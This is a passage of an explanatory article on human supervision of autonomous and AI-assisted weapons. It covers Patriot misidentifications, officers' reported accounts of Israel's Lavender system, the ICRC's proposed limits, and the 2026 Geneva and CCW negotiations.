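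The British inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, because of how the aircraft was descending. The classification criteria were broad and covered threats from around the world, not only those expected from Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

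The crew supervising the software had little except its own output to check it against. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see other units' wider picture of the airspace.

Patriot crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than missiles. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would produce about eight false alarms, almost as many as the real missiles. The task force also found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, argued in "Patriot Wars" (2017) that people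 are bad at monitoring a system for long hours and then making a decision in a few seconds.

Patriot's software followed written rules and was not a trained perception model, so the shootdowns are not evidence about drift or printed patterns. They do show how much supervision depends on the risk of waiting. A minute's delay could have killed the Patriot crew if the object on the radar had been a missile, while an officer who waits a minute above the market road risks losing a truck.

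### What officers reported about Lavender

The most serious allegations about supervision in a recent war concern Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 of them. Abraham published their account in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Lavender does not interpret camera images, but it raises the same question as systems that do about what a person adds to a model's output.

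According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred people the system had marked, found that it was right about 90% of the time, and then approved wide use of the results. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

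The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each one. Nobody has published the logs that would show how long reviews took or how many targets the reviewers rejected. Several officers gave similar accounts of work they said they had done, which makes the accounts somewhat more credible, but outsiders cannot verify their figures.

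If the figures are right, the check could have caught few errors. Of 1,000 people marked, about 100 would be marked wrongly. Suppose ten of those were women. A reviewer who confirmed only that each target was a man would remove the ten and approve the other 990, of whom 90 (9.1%) would still be wrongly marked. The 90% figure also depends on what the army counted as a correct identification. One officer said that the developers had trained the system on data that included civil defence workers, who are normally civilians.

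The estimate of expected harm was reportedly no more reliable. The officers said that software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five, even if relatives had moved in. The officers also described strikes on houses that the target had already left.

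Schmitt and Thurnher defended preset casualty limits on the assumption that commanders would keep them conservative and would know the military value of each type of target. A limit of 15 or 20 deaths for a junior fighter is hard to call conservative. If the person targeted is not a fighter, there is no military advantage to weigh against those deaths.

### Every possible strike

Because a supervisor may be overloaded, biased or cut off from the weapon, the ICRC also wants to restrict what an autonomous weapon can encounter. The commander has to judge every possible strike before activating the weapon, without choosing the exact target, place or time.

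A commander must judge the proportionality of each strike individually, rather than by an average across possible strikes, because the ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack. Suppose an army truck might stop at any of ten places along a road, and a strike would kill nobody at nine of them but 30 children at the tenth, beside a school. The average is three deaths. Even if destroying the truck would justify four, the strike beside the school would be disproportionate, and the commander could not offset it against the nine that would kill nobody.

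The commander must also allow for the ways the weapon can fail. The ICRC lists error and malfunction, tampering such as an adversarial attack, and the weapon's reaction to deception and other countermeasures. It draws a comparison with guided bombs, whose users must understand the guidance system well enough to know how smoke affects a laser or how false signals affect satellite navigation.

Read literally, the test would rule out every weapon, because nobody can be certain about all possible strikes. The ICRC elsewhere asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty", which is the better reading and fits the Galić standard. The commander would have to identify the kinds of strike that are reasonably foreseeable and have good grounds for thinking each one lawful. No commander could do that on the market road. To pass the test, the commander would have to reduce the kinds of strike that are possible,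 which all of the ICRC's proposed limits help to do.

| Limit | What the model no longer has to perceive | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature | Who is using a vehicle or building | Requisitioned lorries, occupied houses |
| No people as targets | Who is fighting, wounded or surrendering | Automatic fire against infantry |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Who and what is near the target | Most use in and around towns |
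| Small area | Places nobody has surveyed | Searches for targets whose position is unknown |
| Short duration | Changes long after activation | Lying in wait for targets that appear briefly |
| Few strikes | Nothing, but a repeated error does less harm | Large swarms, defence against salvos |

Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so their legal status rarely changes between activation and strike. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning, by contrast, may be taking people to work by the afternoon. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would remove the kind of drift in which an object looks the same but its use changes. The limit would help less with the truck at the market, because a purpose-built army truck is arguably military by nature and the trader's onion truck is the same model. A camera would still have to tell them apart. In Ukraine,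 drones that find their own targets have attacked supply vehicles, so the limit would deprive an army of a capability it already values.

The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a person's status can change within seconds and depends on things sensors detect poorly. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one raising it to fire may produce similar sensor readings. Under a ban, the model would still have to detect people to spare them, but it would not have to sort them into fighters and civilians, so an opponent could gain nothing by making bags look like rifles. The ban would seriously disadvantage an army defending its positions against infantry, and an opponent might respond by leaving its vehicles behind and advancing on foot.

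The most effective limit for proportionality is to keep the weapon away from civilians. Where no civilians are present, a model that fails to detect people cannot distort the estimate of expected civilian harm, and an opponent who deceives the model mostly causes the deployer to waste munitions. Someone still has to establish that no civilians are in the area, using a method that does not rely on the same model. Opponents can also benefit from this limit by staying in towns, although an army could still attack them there with weapons that a person aims.

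Limits on area and time reduce a munition's exposure to situations in which a strike would be unlawful. Suppose that such a situation arises on each kilometre of road once every 50 hours on average, perhaps because a bus stops beside an army vehicle. If the munition watches five kilometres for two hours, the chance of at least one such situation is 18%. If it watches 500 metres for ten minutes, the chance is 0.2%. But a mobile missile launcher that leaves its shelter for five minutes a day would almost always escape a munition with the tighter limits.

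A limit on the number of strikes matters most when weapons share a fault. In the earlier example of a hundred munitions, after one mistaken attack, the chance that the next would also be mistaken rose from 1% to 36%. If the weapons had to stop after each strike until a person checked the result, the other munitions would not repeat the error, provided the person could find out what the first one had hit.

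States have accepted comparable rules before. A 1996 protocol requires armies to fence, monitor or limit the life of certain landmines, and in 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The Convention on Cluster Munitions limits both the number of strikes and the targets for a sensor-triggered weapon. Its ban exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

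### The case against new limits

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law already forbids everything that should be forbidden. Proportionality, distinction and precautions apply to every weapon, and a commander who activates a munition over a crowded market without good grounds already violates them. The ICRC agrees with much of this, since it derives its limits largely from existing rules and thinks a rigorous weapons review should lead to many of them. But it also holds that existing law does not answer every humanitarian, legal and ethical question these weapons raise, and that states disagree about what the rules require. It therefore wants a treaty that clarifies the existing rules and adds to them. The disagreement between states is a good reason to clarify the law, but it also means that part of the dispute is about who gets to apply the law to each case.

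Fixed limits can also forbid strikes that proportionality would allow. For example, a munition that waits for a lone tank in a village might endanger only an abandoned barn, but the ICRC's limit would forbid the strike because the barn is a civilian object. If the army shelled the village with unguided artillery instead, the limit would have made civilians less safe. The duty to take precautions might forbid the shelling, but only if a less harmful alternative was feasible.

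People make mistakes too. In August 2021, American analysts watched a white car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike on it killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force investigation found confirmation bias and communication failures. The mistake happened even though nobody had deceived the analysts and they had independent video.

Arkin, the designer of the ethical governor, has long argued that robots could do better than soldiers because they need not protect themselves. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is armed may shoot first, whereas a machine can wait and risk being destroyed. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued more broadly that autonomy could improve commanders' awareness of civilians, make weapons more accurate, let stray munitions destroy themselves and reduce the need for immediate fire in self-defence. According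 to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

Some of these benefits are real and do not depend on perception, as with a self-destruct timer, which works in any weather. The claim about accuracy rests on how well the system perceives its surroundings. Supporters of that claim have so far given reasons why autonomous weapons could spare civilians, but no measurements showing that they do so where civilians live.

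### A comparison that would settle it

The nearest thing to a public comparison of soldiers and the Maven software is the finding that soldiers recognised 84% of tanks and Maven about 60%. It did not cover recognition of civilians or test soldiers working with the software.

A useful trial would compare the options a commander has: the munition on its own, the same munition with an officer approving each strike, the artillery or aircraft the army would otherwise use, and holding fire. Testers can rarely confirm who and what was present in a real battle, so they would have to stage scenes with actors, vehicles and decoys whose identity and number they know. They would run the trial in several places, repeat it after some months, and have a red team try to deceive both the officers and the model. They would report civilians harmed per military target destroyed, because errors per shot would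 make a weapon that needs more shots per target look safer than it is.

If officers wrongly strike civilians in 2% of scenes and the munition does so in 1%, such a trial would need about 2,300 scenes for the officers and 2,300 for the munition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need the same number again for each additional set of conditions.

An autonomous weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike can still kill more civilians overall if it is used more often. Suppose strikes under human control kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, and an army makes 100 of them a month. If an autonomous weapon kills only 0.2 per strike but is cheap enough to use 300 times a month, the monthly toll rises from 40 to 60. The increase would be lawful if every strike was proportionate, but it would be false to claim that autonomy had reduced civilian harm.

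### The Geneva text of September 2026

States have been arguing about these limits in the Geneva expert group, which adopted its final report by consensus on 5 September 2026. The non-binding report sets out elements that a future instrument might contain, and its drafts show which limits states would accept.

The December 2025 draft, which the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed, came close to several of the ICRC's proposals. It would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Under the draft, states "should" also restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and take measures against automation bias. It did not ban weapons that target people or confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and it did not use the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable".

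Those terms were in the draft the chair circulated in July 2026. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called them essential and urged states to keep them. It also objected that the July draft had dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature. But the December draft said only "military objects", which is looser than the objection suggests and might include a bus full of soldiers.

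On 3 September the chair presented another revision. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the contested terms as agreed concepts in the law of armed conflict. He kept the paragraph that used them and added explanations of what they meant there. He removed another paragraph, which in the December version had told states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Several states later said they regretted its removal.

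Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text omits the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which were cut on the final night, as well as references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. It says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. It also credits the text with affirming that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and with restricting systems that cannot comply. A week later, the chair presented the report to the preparatory meeting and said that the report's measures against risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

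Deleting "reliable" from the Geneva text has limited legal effect, because a commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects still cannot make a reasonable proportionality judgement. The word would also have been vague without an error rate, as is the American directive's requirement for realistic tests. But states did lose a shared expectation, which they could have built on, that an army should be able to show how often its weapon makes errors.

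States also interpret the same few words differently. Another United Nations transcript shows that, just before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. Austria called the result well below its expectations but wanted negotiations to start from it.

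### Two more years

Before the convention's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call for a negotiated instrument, according to News. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines.

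NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. The conference did not adopt their proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop".

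The difference is smaller than the campaigners' disappointment suggests. Under the new mandate, an expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a treaty remained open, while the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single state could block a binding instrument in 2028.
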